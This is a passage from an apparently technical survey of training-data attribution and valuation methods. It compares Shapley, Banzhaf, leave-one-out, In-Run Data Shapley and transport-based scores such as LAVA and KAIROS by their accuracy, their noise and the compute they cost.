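| Random mixes | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| One test example per replay | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.41 |

Replaying all 500 examples separately gives a score of 0.91 on CIFAR-10 and 0.995 on TinyStories. With a tenth of the replays, SPELL reaches a little under 40% of the best possible score.

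MAGE does worse than random mixes here, but it has the lowest reconstruction error of any practical method. On CIFAR-10 with 50 replays, its relative error was 0.49, compared with 0.62 for random mixes and 0.84 for SPELL. The two measures rank the methods differently because a few test images have very large scores. In a set of 1,000, the top quarter accounted for 99% of the table's total squared size. With 500 replays for that set, MAGE reconstructed the half of the rows with the largest scores almost exactly, but recovered little of the other half.

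A user can check for this imbalance before running any replays, because the size of a test example's gradient predicted the size of its row almost perfectly. MAGE suits someone who cares about the largest effects, while SPELL suits someone who cares equally about every prediction. If only a few predictions matter, replaying each one separately is better, because the shared estimates are much less accurate.

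### Picking a window, matching the optimiser and validating

Most of these methods cannot be applied properly after a training run unless someone kept, at a minimum, the order of the data, the learning rate at each step, the random seeds, and checkpoints that include the optimiser's running averages as well as the parameters.

The formula should follow the actual update rule, including momentum, weight decay and any gradient clipping. One way to check this is to compare the predicted and actual changes in test loss over a single recorded step. If they disagree, there is no point in applying the formula to more steps. An approximation that assumes SGD may still be useful for finding label errors in a run that used AdamW, but its scores shouldn't be presented as the effects of removing examples.

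For a model trained from scratch, 100 steps is a reasonable first window. The user can record the size of the backward vector at each step, since steady growth shows roughly where the scores will overflow. But a window can fail long before the scores overflow, as the 400-step arithmetic window did, so only retraining can show whether a longer one is safe. Lower learning rates allow longer windows. When Deng and colleagues chose training data for a digit classifier by its predicted effect a fixed number of steps ahead, the best distance was 5 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, 10 steps at 0.001 and 25 steps at 0.0001.

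One window covers only part of the run, so it makes sense to use several at different stages, including periods when the test loss is falling quickly. The scores describe the loss at the end of the window, so they don't show whether an example's effect lasts until the end of training. SOURCE may be better for that, since it covers the whole run, but Lee and colleagues could not test it on their models because it exceeded their computing budget.

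To validate a window, the user retrains from its first checkpoint several times, leaving out a different random subset of the data each time and keeping everything else the same, and then computes the LDS. For one window of the larger arithmetic model, the 48 retrainings together processed about 40% as much text as the original training run. Forty-eight full retrainings would have processed more than 100 times as much text as these did. The subsets should be about as large as the deletion the user has in mind, because a high LDS when 1% of the data is removed doesn't guarantee a high LDS when 20% is removed.

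A window that passes this test supports claims about that run. Before using the scores to pick data for another model, the user should repeat the window with a different seed and compare the rankings. If individual examples change rank but groups of similar examples do not, as in the arithmetic study, the user should delete a whole group and retrain before judging its value.

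## Budgeting for retraining and for random variation between runs

Most of the estimates discussed so far try to predict the results of retraining, so someone with enough compute could skip them and retrain. The compute needed depends on how many different training sets the chosen definition of value requires, and on how many runs each set needs to distinguish the effect of the data from random variation.

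### Counting the trainings

Leave-one-out values for $n$ examples take $n+1$ trainings, one on all the data and one without each example. Exact Shapley values take one training for each of the $2^n$ subsets. With 1,000 examples, that is 1,001 trainings for leave-one-out and about $10^{301}$ for Shapley.

Monte Carlo Shapley averages over a random sample of orderings instead of all of them. For each sampled ordering, the software adds the examples one at a time, retrains after each addition and credits the new example with the change in score. With $n$ examples, this takes up to $n$ trainings per ordering, so 100 orderings of 1,000 examples take up to 100,000 trainings. The sampling error falls with the square root of the number of orderings, so halving it takes four times as many orderings.

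Ghorbani and Zou's truncated Monte Carlo method reduces the number of trainings by stopping partway through each ordering of the examples. It stops once the score is within a chosen tolerance of the full model's score, and records a contribution of zero for every remaining example. If the score levels off after a fifth of the data, the method skips four fifths of the trainings.

Truncation discards the late contributions, which are most like leave-one-out values, and assumes that a score stays at the final level once it reaches it. For example, with the points 2, 4 and 9 and a tolerance of 1, an ordering that starts with the 4 stops immediately, because the loss of 0 is within 1 of the full model's loss of 1. If the 9 came next, it would be assigned a contribution of zero, although adding it would have raised the loss by 6.25. The assumption usually holds better for large datasets, but a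 lucky training run can also end an ordering too soon.

Datamodels use each trained model to help score every training example. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 models on random halves of them. They trained more for some other subset sizes, up to 1.5 million models on random tenths. Each model trained on half the data took 17 seconds on one GPU, so the 300,000 took about 59 GPU-days. The same models can be used for every test image, so explaining more predictions requires no more training.

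The number of models needed also depends on what the regression assumes. Ilyas and colleagues added a penalty that pushes most scores to zero, because most training images should hardly affect any given prediction. With the best penalty, 10,000 models gave a smaller prediction error than 300,000 models without one.

### How many runs it takes to see one example

Suppose the scores of networks trained on the same data have a standard deviation of $s$ between runs, and removing an example changes the average score by $d$. The difference between the average of $k$ runs with the example and $k$ runs without it has a standard error of $s\sqrt{2/k}$. For $d$ to equal two standard errors,

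$$k=\frac{8s^2}{d^2}.$$

If a classifier's accuracy varies by 0.2 percentage points between runs and one example is worth 0.01 points, then $k$ is 3,200 on each side. Even with that many runs, the measured difference would be less than two standard errors about half the time. It would take about twice as many runs for the difference to reach two standard errors 80% of the time.

The runs on the full dataset can serve as the comparison for every example, so valuing 1,000 examples would take 3,200 × 1,001 trainings, or about 3.2 million. At 17 seconds each, that would take one GPU about 21 months. If none of the examples had any effect, about 45 would still pass the two-standard-error test by chance.

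Valuing a group takes far fewer runs than valuing a single example because $d$ is squared. If the effects of ten such examples add up, removing them together changes the accuracy by 0.1 points, and detecting that change takes 32 runs on each side. Removing a hundred changes it by 1 point, and one run on each side is enough. Reusing the same random seeds on both sides can also reduce $k$, but only to the extent that the paired runs stay alike. Schioppa and colleagues found that runs can drift apart even when the batches come in the same order.

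### The part of the error that data cannot explain

More computation can reduce one part of a prediction's error but not the other. Let $f(S)$ be the output of a single model trained on subset $S$, $\bar f(S)$ the average output over many runs on that subset, and $g(S)$ the output that a set of scores predicts. The expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(S)-g(S))^2\big]=\big(\bar f(S)-g(S)\big)^2+\text{Var}\,f(S).$$

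Better scores reduce the error in predicting the average result across runs. The variation between runs on the same data would remain even if the scores predicted every average perfectly. Ilyas and colleagues estimated how much error this variation adds to their datamodels' predictions, so that they could tell how much of the total error was worth trying to remove.

Random variation between runs also limits the correlation that any test against retrained models can show. Suppose the average output varies as much between subsets as single outputs vary between runs on one subset. A perfect predictor of the averages would have a correlation of only 0.71 with single runs, but 0.995 with averages of 100 runs. Ilyas and colleagues measured their correlation of above 0.99 against averages of 100 models per subset. A low LDS can therefore mean that the scores are poor or that the evaluator trained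 too few models on each subset.

### One model or the average model

Fixing the initial parameters and data order, as MAGIC does, removes the variation but ties the scores to one run. Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024) argue in *Data Shapley in One Training Run* that people usually want to know what the data contributed to the model they trained and deployed, and that an average over retrainings can't measure this. Their argument is persuasive when a dispute concerns one model, such as a dispute over whether a company owes a writer for a text used to train its chatbot.

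Someone choosing data for the next model needs the average effect across runs rather than the effect in a single run, because the next run will start from different parameters. In the arithmetic study, MAGIC's rankings did not hold for other seeds.

Averages can also hide effects that matter. Mlodozeniec and colleagues treat training as drawing one model at random from a distribution that depends on the data. Their framework, distributional attribution, defines an example's influence as the difference between the distributions of an output with and without that example in the training data. The user can measure this difference as the change in mean or variance, or as the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far one distribution has to move to become the other.

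In a small artificial regression task, removing the example with the largest Wasserstein distance changed the average prediction only modestly but made the predictions vary much more between runs. A different example had the largest effect on the mean. A search of handwritten digits also found examples predicted to affect the variance a lot and the mean only a little, and retraining confirmed the predicted changes.

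Researchers can estimate the effect of removing a training example without retraining. They train several models with the example and differentiate through each run to estimate how the outputs would change without it. Because the outputs with and without the example come from the same runs, much of the random variation cancels when they are compared. Each example needs its own derivative computation, though the memory required doesn't grow with the length of training. The estimates also share the weaknesses of unrolling, and the evidence for changes in variance comes from small tasks.

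### Influence as a hypothesis test

Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *F-INE*, start from a case in which removing either of two training examples has the same average effect. Removing the first always raises accuracy by 0.1%, while removing the second raises it by 1% but only in one run out of ten. Someone who plans to retrain once should remove the first, but someone who plans to train many models and keep the best should remove the second.

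They define influence by how easily a statistical test could tell, from a result such as the test loss, whether a model had trained on the example. Any such test makes two kinds of error. It can conclude that the example was missing when it was present, at a rate $\alpha$, or that it was present when it was missing. Let $\beta(\alpha)$ be the lowest achievable rate of the second error for a given rate of the first. If the results follow normal distributions with the same spread, a single number describes the whole trade-off:

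$$\mu=\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)-\Phi^{-1}(\beta(\alpha)),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The size of $\mu$ is the distance between the two means in standard deviations, or $d/s$ in the earlier notation. For an effect of 0.01 points and a spread of 0.2, $\mu$ is 0.05, and the best guess from one trained model would be right only 51% of the time.

Panda and colleagues prove that the trade-off approaches this normal form when training consists of many similar small steps. Their algorithm, f-INE, uses this result to estimate $\mu$ from a single run. At each step, it takes the dot product of the test gradient with the gradient of a random batch that includes the example, and with the gradient of one that excludes it. It then measures how far apart the two sets of products are.

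This saves much retraining, but the steps of one run all start from the same initial parameters, so they are an imperfect substitute for separate runs. The theory gives only an upper limit on how influence accumulates over the steps. The normal form also assumes that the variance is the same with and without the example, so it leaves out the changes in variance that Mlodozeniec and colleagues found.

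Panda and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits and found that swapping the positions of two training images changed the score of one of them a lot under influence functions, TRAK and TracIn. Across random seeds, f-INE selected much more consistent sets of examples than these methods did. This consistency doesn't show that f-INE is accurate, since a method that always returned the same list would be perfectly consistent. f-INE also reliably detected poisoned training examples that had steered the opinions of the language model Llama-3.1-8B, which is more relevant to its accuracy.

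### Why Banzhaf rankings are steadier

Wang and Jia measured how much training noise changes each kind of data value. They used 2,000 CIFAR-10 images, a tenth of them with wrong labels, and a budget of 50,000 sampled subsets for each kind of value. They trained five models with different seeds on every subset, which gave five rankings of the images for each kind of value. The average Spearman correlation between these rankings was 0.001 for leave-one-out, 0.038 for Shapley and 0.856 for Banzhaf.

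Much of this difference comes from the way they estimate Banzhaf values. They draw subsets in which each example has an even chance of appearing, train a model on each subset, and compute

$$\hat\phi(i)=\text{average score with }i-\text{average score without }i.$$

When values are estimated from subsets, every trained model contributes to every example's value. With 50,000 subsets, an example's value is the difference between two average scores, one from about 25,000 models trained with the example and one from about 25,000 trained without it. The same number of trainings covers only 25 orderings of 2,000 examples, so a Shapley value would be an average of 25 noisy differences. By the standard-error formula above, the training noise in the Shapley estimate would be about 32 times as large.

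Wang and Jia acknowledge that their results depend partly on the estimators, but they prove that no other semivalue is the difference between two plain averages of this kind, so only the Banzhaf value reduces the number of training runs in this way. In the earlier illustration, 6,400 random subsets would give about 3,200 runs with each example and 3,200 without it, compared with 3.2 million runs for leave-one-out. In practice, more subsets would be needed because the scores also vary with which other examples are in the subset. The Banzhaf value also describes an example's effect on models trained on about half the data, which may differ from its effect on the full model.

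Their theoretical argument for Banzhaf doesn't depend on the estimator. They consider two examples, one of which beats the other by an average of at least $\tau$ at every subset size. The safety margin is the smallest change in the subsets' scores that could reverse the order of the two examples, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes in score over all subsets. With ten examples, the margin is $\tau$ for leave-one-out, $5.8\tau$ for Shapley and $16\tau$ for Banzhaf, the largest of any semivalue.

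In general, the Banzhaf margin is $\tau 2^{n/2-1}$, which grows exponentially with $n$, but the total noise grows equally fast. If every subset's score has an error of size $s$, the total is $s2^{n/2}$, so the guarantee holds only if $s$ is below $\tau/2$, however many examples there are. The margin is for the worst possible pattern of errors, and ordinary training noise is much less harmful. The other two margins shrink relative to the noise as $n$ grows.

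A steadier ranking is not always more useful. When Wang and Jia weighted training examples by their values, Banzhaf values gave the best or joint best accuracy on 11 of 13 datasets. For finding mislabelled examples, they were best on only six. Shapley values were best on three, including a dataset of fraud records, where their F1 score was 0.65 against 0.47 for Banzhaf values.

### Cheaper models: nearest neighbours and small networks

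One way to avoid retraining an expensive model is to value the data for a model that needs almost no training. Jia, Dao and colleagues published a fast exact formula for nearest-neighbour classifiers in 2019. In the simplest version, the classifier copies the label of the single closest training example, and the utility is 1 if the label is correct and 0 otherwise. Sort the $n$ training examples from nearest to farthest, and let $y_i$ be 1 if example $i$ has the correct label and 0 if not. The Shapley values are

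$$\phi_n=\frac{y_n}{n},\qquad \phi_i=\phi_{i+1}+\frac{y_i-y_{i+1}}{i}.$$

If the nearest and farthest of three examples have the correct label and the middle one has a wrong label, their values, from nearest to farthest, are 5/6, −1/6 and 1/3. Most of the computation is sorting, so the values can be computed for very large datasets. *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification* (2026) covers Banzhaf values for k-nearest-neighbors classifiers.

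These values are exact for the nearest-neighbour classifier, but not for the user's own model. If the distances come from a network's internal features, the values describe how useful the examples are once those features exist, not what the examples contributed to learning them. Wang and colleagues point out that it is unclear how well such substitutes match the original model, or what their values mean for it.

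A smaller version of the same network is a closer substitute. To test whether data affect small and large models alike, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, trained language models of different sizes on ten collections of text and compared their losses on six test sets. The losses of models with 57 million parameters generally correlated highly with those of models with 760 million, although the small models used 175 times less compute. The correlation sometimes held even when the small models did no better than random guessing on a task.

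The agreement was weaker for the smallest models, which had 40 million parameters and used 370 times less compute than the largest. Their results tracked those of the large models well on four test sets but poorly on SQuAD and TriviaQA, which test question answering. These comparisons also involve whole collections of text, which have much larger effects than single examples.

Khaddaj and colleagues computed TRAK scores for single training images with small networks and used them to predict the losses of a large one. On ImageNet, even networks 1,000 times smaller reduced the LDS only from 0.21 to 0.19. Using a small network therefore does little harm to TRAK, but an LDS of 0.21 is too low to show that single examples influence small and large networks in the same way. Khaddaj and colleagues also used small language models to select training data for a large one. The benefit began to shrink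 when the small model used a quarter of the large one's compute, so a substitute that works for one task may be too small for another.

### Unlearning instead of retraining

Another approach tries to remove data from the original model. *Losing is for Cherishing* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2025) replaces each retraining in Monte Carlo Shapley with machine unlearning, which adjusts a trained model to make it behave as if it had never seen some of its data. The method takes steps that raise the loss on the data to be removed, with one penalty for moving the parameters away from their original values and another for changing the model's outputs on the test set.

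Ma and colleagues report that their method matches the accuracy of leading valuation methods with orders of magnitude less computation. It still needs up to $n$ unlearnings per ordering. They recognise two sources of bias: the randomness of training and the imperfect removal of data. Imperfect removal is likely to cause the most bias for small subsets, because the method has to make a fully trained model behave like one trained on almost no data. The penalty on changed outputs also uses the same test set on which the method measures the fall in performance, so the penalty may shrink that fall.

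Unlearning can also value a dataset for someone who has only that dataset and the finished model. Ma and colleagues treat the dataset $T$ and all the remaining data $R$ as two players, for which the Shapley value is

$$\phi_T=\tfrac12\big[U(T\cup R)-U(R)\big]+\tfrac12\big[U(T)-U(\varnothing)\big].$$

They estimate $U(R)$ by unlearning $T$ and get $U(T)$ by training a new model on $T$ alone. Merging all the other players into one changes the value even if the unlearning is perfect. In the three-point example, the 9 would be worth −4.5 instead of −3.75. In a data market, a contributor's payment would therefore depend on how the other contributors had been grouped.

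### In-Run Data Shapley

Wang and colleagues avoid retraining by splitting the credit for each step of a single run. Suppose a step uses a batch $B$, starting from parameters $w_t$, and subtracts $\eta$ times the sum of the gradients. Let $g_z$ be the gradient on training example $z$ and $\ell$ the validation loss. For any subset $S$ of the batch, define the utility as the fall in validation loss if the step had used only $S$:

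$$U_t(S)=\ell(w_t)-\ell\Big(w_t-\eta\sum_{z\in S}g_z\Big).$$

The starting point $w_t$ is always the one that the actual run reached. A single step is usually small, so a Taylor expansion approximates this fall well. With $v$ as the gradient and $H$ as the Hessian of the validation loss at $w_t$,

$$U_t(S)\approx\eta\sum_{z\in S}v^\top g_z-\frac{\eta^2}{2}\sum_{z\in S}\sum_{z'\in S}g_z^\top Hg_{z'}.$$

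In the first sum, each example adds the same amount whatever else is in the subset, so this amount is its Shapley value. The second sum consists of interactions between pairs, and the Shapley value splits each one equally between the two examples. An example's value for the step is therefore

$$\phi_z=\eta\,v^\top g_z-\frac{\eta^2}{2}\,g_z^\top H\sum_{z'\in B}g_{z'}.$$

The Shapley value of a sum of utilities is the sum of their Shapley values, so In-Run Data Shapley adds up the values from each training step. The first-order version keeps only the gradient products, as TracIn does, but includes every layer and uses every step instead of a few checkpoints. On GPT-2, the first-order approximation of a step's change in loss was generally within 10% of the true change, and the second-order approximation within 4%.

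The products can be computed without a separate gradient for every example, which would be slow to compute. In a simple layer, an example's gradient is the outer product of the layer's input $a$ and the gradient at its output, $\delta$. The product of two examples' gradients is then $(a_1^\top a_2)(\delta_1^\top\delta_2)$, and ordinary training already computes all four vectors. With the validation example added to the batch, one backward pass gives every product. The first-order version ran almost as fast as normal training, and the second-order version took about twice as long.

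As with TracIn, the values measure progress during one run, not the effect of retraining. Suppose the three-point model starts at a prediction of 0 and trains on all three points at every step, with $\eta=0.05$. The loss is quadratic, so the second-order formula is exact.

| Steps | Value of the 2 | Value of the 4 | Value of the 9 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 5.85 | 9.75 |
| 20 | 8.5 | 6.2 | 0.3 | 15 |
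| 50 | 26.5 | 12.2 | −23.7 | 15 |

The 9 gets most of the credit for the first step because it pulls the prediction hardest, in a direction that reduces the loss. By step 20, the prediction is within 0.01 of 5 and hardly moves afterwards. At every later step, the 2 and the 4 still pull it down towards the target while the 9 pulls it up, so their values keep growing in opposite directions. The total matches the fall in loss, but the individual values depend on how long training continues after the model has stopped changing. A learning rate that shrinks towards zero limits this effect.

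### What In-Run values found, and the change to Adam

Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2 on about 10 billion tokens from the Pile, a large collection of text. About 16% of the passages had negative values. When they removed these passages and retrained, the model reached a test loss of 3.75 in about 25% fewer steps. Filtering with influence functions also helped, but slightly less. This is good evidence that the scores can be useful for another run, even though they describe only the first.

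The values also changed during training. For a validation text about mathematics, the value of general web pages was positive at first, then negative, and eventually near zero. A score for the whole run can hide such changes.

In another experiment, the researchers used rewritten versions of a training passage as validation texts and checked how highly the original ranked among about 320,000 passages. When the new text shared only the topic, the original had an average rank of 142 by In-Run Data Shapley, 292 by influence functions and 20,917 by a measure of shared words. Wang and colleagues argue that copyright owners may therefore deserve payment even for outputs that don't resemble their work. The ranks show that In-Run Data Shapley detects more than copied wording, but not that the model would have done worse on the new text without the original passage.

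In-Run Data Shapley requires the validation data before training starts, although saved checkpoints allow an approximation afterwards. Like TracIn, it does not account for how removing data would change later training steps. Its utilities all start from the actual run's parameters, so their sum does not give the performance of any model trained on a subset.

The original formulas also assume plain gradient steps. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, derived a version for Adam that kept 95% of normal training speed and used almost no extra memory. Its scores had a correlation of 0.999 with the actual effects of single Adam steps. The formula for plain steps had a correlation of 0.84, though the paper elsewhere gives 0.74 and 0.11. These results concern immediate effects, and effects at the end of a run are harder to predict, as Deng and colleagues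 found even with their formula for AdamW.

Ding and colleagues also calculated truncated Monte Carlo Shapley values for models trained with plain gradient steps and with Adam. They found a correlation of only 0.06 between the two sets of values and concluded that data values depend on the optimiser. Training noise could explain the low correlation instead, because Wang and Jia found a correlation of 0.038 between Shapley rankings from runs that differed only in their random seeds.

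Random variation between runs makes some of the filtering results hard to judge. With 5,000 film-review sentences, accuracy was 88.8% after deleting the lowest-valued 10% and 87.0% after deleting 10% at random. When 20% was deleted, the difference averaged over three seeds was only 0.35 percentage points, or about three of the 872 validation examples.

### Setting the budget

It is worth training the model about 20 times on the same data to estimate $s$ before choosing a method. The number of runs needed is then $8s^2/d^2$, where $d$ is the smallest effect that would change the decision. If that is too many, the user can value larger groups of data or choose a value whose estimate reuses every trained model. The user can also use estimates from a single run, but these measure something different.

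The table assumes 1,000 training examples, one GPU-minute per training run, a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points between runs, and effects of 0.01 percentage points. It also assumes that each unlearning run takes 1% as long as a training run, and that training a small model takes 1/175 as long, with the same standard deviation between runs. The Banzhaf rows leave out the variation caused by the other examples in each subset.

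| Method | Trainings | GPU time | What the values describe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour Shapley | None beyond the existing model | Seconds | Contribution to a nearest-neighbour classifier |
| In-Run Data Shapley | 1 | 1 to 2 minutes | Share of one run's progress |
| Banzhaf with small models | 6,400 small models | 37 minutes | Average effect on small models trained on about half the data |
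| Leave-one-out, one run each | 1,001 | 17 hours | Mostly training noise |
| Unlearning Shapley, 100 orderings | Up to 100,000 unlearnings | Up to 17 hours | Average effect on models that imitate retraining |
| Banzhaf | 6,400 | 4.4 days | Average effect on models trained on about half the data |
| Shapley, 100 orderings, truncated after a fifth of the data | 20,000 | 14 days | Average early effect, with late effects set to zero |
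| Shapley, 100 orderings | 100,000 | 69 days | Average effect over subsets of all sizes, still with much noise |
| Leave-one-out, 3,200 runs each | 3.2 million | 6.1 years | Average effect of removing one example from the full data |
| Exact Shapley | About $10^{301}$ | Impossible | Average effect over every subset |

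## Valuing data without measuring loss changes

Some methods value training data without estimating how removing an example would change a model's loss. They avoid much of the trouble with retraining, convergence and damping, but each relies on something else, such as a clean validation set, good features or the theory of an idealised network.

### Optimal transport and LAVA

One approach compares the training data with the validation data and ignores the learning algorithm. Each training example is like a pile of earth and each validation example is like a hole, with just enough earth in total to fill the holes. Optimal transport fills them with the least work, where the work of moving earth is its mass times the distance it travels. The minimum total work, called the Wasserstein distance, measures how different the two datasets are. In the running example, the points 2, 4 and 9 each hold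 a third of the earth and the only hole is at 4, so the distance is (2 + 0 + 5)/3, or about 2.33.

LAVA, the method that Just and Kang proposed for pricing data before anyone has chosen a model, uses this distance in place of the validation loss. They prove that, for models and losses that do not change too sharply,

$$\text{validation loss}\le\text{training loss}+C\times\text{distance}+\text{an error term}.$$

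The constant $C$ depends on how sharply the model and the loss can change. The error term is small if similar inputs nearly always have the same label in both datasets. Because the result is only an upper bound, a small distance helps guarantee a good model, but the model can still be good when the distance is large.

Examples have labels as well as features, and there is no obvious distance between "cat" and "dog". LAVA defines this distance as the transport distance between the training images labelled "cat" and the validation images labelled "dog". The distance between two examples is then the distance between their features plus a multiple of the distance between their labels.

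LAVA values single examples using the dual problem, a second way of computing the same distance. The dual problem assigns a number $f_i$ to each training example $i$ and a number $g_j$ to each validation example $j$, so that $f_i+g_j$ never exceeds the distance between $i$ and $j$. The largest possible sum of the average $f$ and the average $g$ equals the transport distance. Standard solvers return these numbers along with the transport distance, so they require no extra computation.

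The price $f_i$ is the rate at which the distance grows as example $i$ gets more mass. The total mass has to stay the same, so any extra must come from the other examples. LAVA's value for an example is therefore

$$v_i=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\ne i}f_j-f_i.$$

In the running example, the points 2, 4 and 9 have prices of 2, 0 and 5, which are their distances from the target. Their values are 0.5, 3.5 and −4. Each point has a third of the mass, so we divide these values by three to get 0.17, 1.17 and −1.33, which are exactly the changes in distance from deleting each point.

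With more validation examples, the values assigned to examples may change once enough mass has moved. Just and Kang found that their predictions were guaranteed only for changes of about 5% to 25% of an example's mass. Deleting an example removes all of its mass. In the two cases they plotted, the predictions stayed close to the actual results well beyond the guaranteed range.

LAVA ranks the 4 first because it matches the target, but leave-one-out ranks the 2 first because the model takes an average and the 2 offsets the 9. LAVA uses optimal transport, which moves each point separately, so a point's value doesn't rise when it offsets another point's error.

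LAVA's main use so far is finding corrupted data. Just and Kang added strong noise to 12,500 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, and all of them were among the 15,000 images LAVA valued lowest. LAVA did less well when the bad data resembled the good data. When they hid deer among the trucks, 94% of the first 500 images it flagged were deer, but when they hid cats among the dogs, only 46% were cats. Just and Kang also warn that an attacker could design harmful data to look like clean data.

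### SAVA: transport in batches

LAVA compares every training example with every validation example. Kessler, Le and Nguyen (2024) calculate in *SAVA* that storing these comparisons takes at least 74 gigabytes of memory for 100,000 examples in each set, and 7,450 gigabytes for a million in each.

SAVA divides both datasets into batches and solves a small transport problem for each pair of batches. A table for two batches of 1,024 examples takes only about 8 megabytes. SAVA then treats each batch as a single pile or hole and solves one more transport problem between the batches. An example in training batch $i$ gets the score

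$$s=\sum_j\pi_{ij}\,s_j,$$

where $s_j$ is its LAVA score against validation batch $j$, and $\pi_{ij}$ is the mass that the last problem moves between the two batches. These scores have the opposite sign to the values above, so a high score indicates bad data.

Kessler and colleagues tested SAVA on Clothing1M, which has over a million clothing images from the web with unreliable labels, plus a clean validation set. A classifier trained on all the data was 67.6% accurate. Pruning the data with SAVA raised this to 70.0%, while random pruning made no difference. However, batching loosens the bound on validation loss because the batched distance is never smaller than the full one.

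Both methods also add a smoothing term to the transport problem to make it faster to solve. Just and Kang gave a formula for recovering the exact differences between values from the smoothed solution, but Kessler and colleagues found that the formula was wrong and corrected it.

### KAIROS: a closed-form score

Zhu, Prashant and colleagues (2025) argue in *KAIROS* that the dual prices are a poor basis for values because they may not be unique. Suppose the training and validation sets both consist of the points 0 and 10. The distance between the sets is zero, and deleting either training point raises it to 5, so the two training points should have equal values. But the rules allow the difference between their prices to be anything from −10 to 10, so a solver could rank either one first. Smoothing selects a single solution but introduces a bias. In one of their tests, LAVA's 100 highest-ranked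 examples included only 60% of the correct ones.

KAIROS replaces transport with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which relies on a kernel, a function $k(x,x')$ that measures how similar two examples are. The squared MMD is the average similarity within the training set, plus the average within the validation set, minus twice the average between them. An example's score has a simple formula:

$$s_i=\frac{1}{n_{\text{val}}}\sum_{j}k(x_j^{\text{val}},x_i)-\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\ne i}k(x_j,x_i).$$

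KAIROS gives a training example a high score if it resembles the validation data more than it resembles the rest of the training data. The formula requires no solver, and when new data arrive, only the similarities involving them have to be computed. In a test that ranked examples by how deleting them affects the distance between the training and validation data, KAIROS found 99% of the top 100. The test didn't measure the effect of deletion on retrained models.

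The table shows the results of applying KAIROS to the running example with a common kernel, $\exp(-d^2/2w^2)$, where $d$ is the distance between two points and $w$ is a width the user chooses.

| Training point | Leave-one-out value | LAVA | KAIROS, width 5 | KAIROS, width 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.25 | 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 3.5 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| 9 | 0 | −4 | 0.12 | 0.11 |

KAIROS omits constants that do not affect the ranking, so only the order of its scores matters here. The 2 ranks first when the width is 5, and the 4 ranks first when it is 3.5. Zhu and colleagues set the width to the median distance between pairs of examples, which here is 5 for the training points alone and 3.5 with the validation point included.

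The score above ignores labels. To catch wrong ones, KAIROS trains a classifier on the clean validation data and adds a weighted penalty,

$$-\|\hat p(x_i)-e_{y_i}\|,$$

where $\hat p$ is the classifier's list of class probabilities and $e_{y_i}$ has a 1 for the recorded label and 0 for the others. With two classes, the penalty is −0.14 if the classifier gives the recorded label a probability of 0.9, and −1.27 if it gives 0.1. One version of the formula in the paper omits the minus sign, which would reward wrong labels.

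KAIROS was the best of five methods at finding corrupted data in six of eight tests and second best in the other two. The tests used two image and two text datasets, with 300 validation examples each. On film reviews with noisy wording, KAIROS needed 30 validation examples to match the accuracy LAVA reached with 9,000. When data arrived in 100 batches, KAIROS was 50 times faster than LAVA.

### When Shapley values behave like distances

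Distances and Shapley values can agree when there are many sources of data. Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2026), in *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation*, consider a dataset owner with $n_i$ examples among $I$ owners who have $\bar n$ on average. If the utility is a smooth function of the pooled data's average features, and the other owners are random draws from one population, the owner's Shapley value is approximately

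$$\frac{n_i}{\bar n}\,c_i\,\frac{1}{I}\Big(1+\frac12+\dots+\frac{1}{I-1}\Big).$$

Here $c_i$ measures how far the owner's data differ from everyone else's in a direction that raises the utility. An owner whose data match the average gets a value near zero, however much data they have.

If the utility is the negative squared MMD and each owner has one example, $c_i$ ranks examples in the same order as the KAIROS feature score does in a large dataset. For utilities like this, one could skip the Shapley calculation. But a real model's performance also depends on the amount of training data, which average features do not reflect.

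### Volume and untrained networks

A buyer may have no validation set. Xu and colleagues proposed in 2021 to value data by their volume, a measure of how varied the features are. *OpenDataVal* (2023) gives the formula as

$$U(S)=\sqrt{\det\sum_{i\in S}x_ix_i^\top},$$

where $x_i$ is the list of example $i$'s features. Each example then gets its Shapley value under this utility, which requires no model training but still involves many subsets.

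Part of the motivation is to stop people from profiting by copying data. Under Data Shapley, if one dataset provides all the improvement and someone submits an identical copy, each owner gets half the value. *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley* (2024) finds that a company that copies and repackages other people's data gains value at their expense. The paper's own remedy credits the company only with improvements beyond those the original data provides.

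*A Survey on Data Markets* (2024) explains volume by the intuition that copies add no diversity, but under the plain formula, copying data increases its volume. The volume of 2, 4 and 9 is $\sqrt{4+16+81}$, or 10.0, and including every point twice raises it to 14.2. The robust version of volume, which has a guarantee against replication, therefore has to discount repeated data.

Volume also gives outliers higher values. Removing the 9 lowers the volume by 5.6, while removing the 2 or the 4 lowers it by less than 1. The formula ignores labels, so a wrong label has no effect on an example's value. *OpenDataVal* notes that this often explains poor results in practice.

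The complexity-gap score, which Ki, Choi and Chung (2023) introduce in *Data Valuation Without Training of a Model*, does use labels. It draws on a theory of very wide networks with two layers. Scale every input to length 1 and build a matrix with entries

$$H_{ij}=\frac{x_i^\top x_j\,\big(\pi-\arccos(x_i^\top x_j)\big)}{2\pi}.$$

The quantity $y^\top H^{-1}y$, where $y$ is the list of labels, limits both how far training moves the network's parameters and how large its error on new data can be. An example's score is how much this quantity falls when that example is left out. The score is therefore a leave-one-out value for a theoretical bound instead of a trained model's loss.

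For example, take two inputs at an angle of 60 degrees, with labels of 1 or −1. Either alone has a complexity of 2. Adding the other raises the complexity to 3 if the labels agree, for a score of 1, and to 6 if they differ, for a score of 4. A high score therefore indicates an example that does not fit in with its neighbours. Computing all the scores takes one matrix inversion, though Ki and colleagues had to average over random subsets for large datasets.

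Removing the lowest-scoring 40% of CIFAR-10 reduced accuracy by less than 1%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, only 20% could be removed. The score was also nearly perfect at finding wrong labels on simple pictures of clothing, but worse on CIFAR-100.

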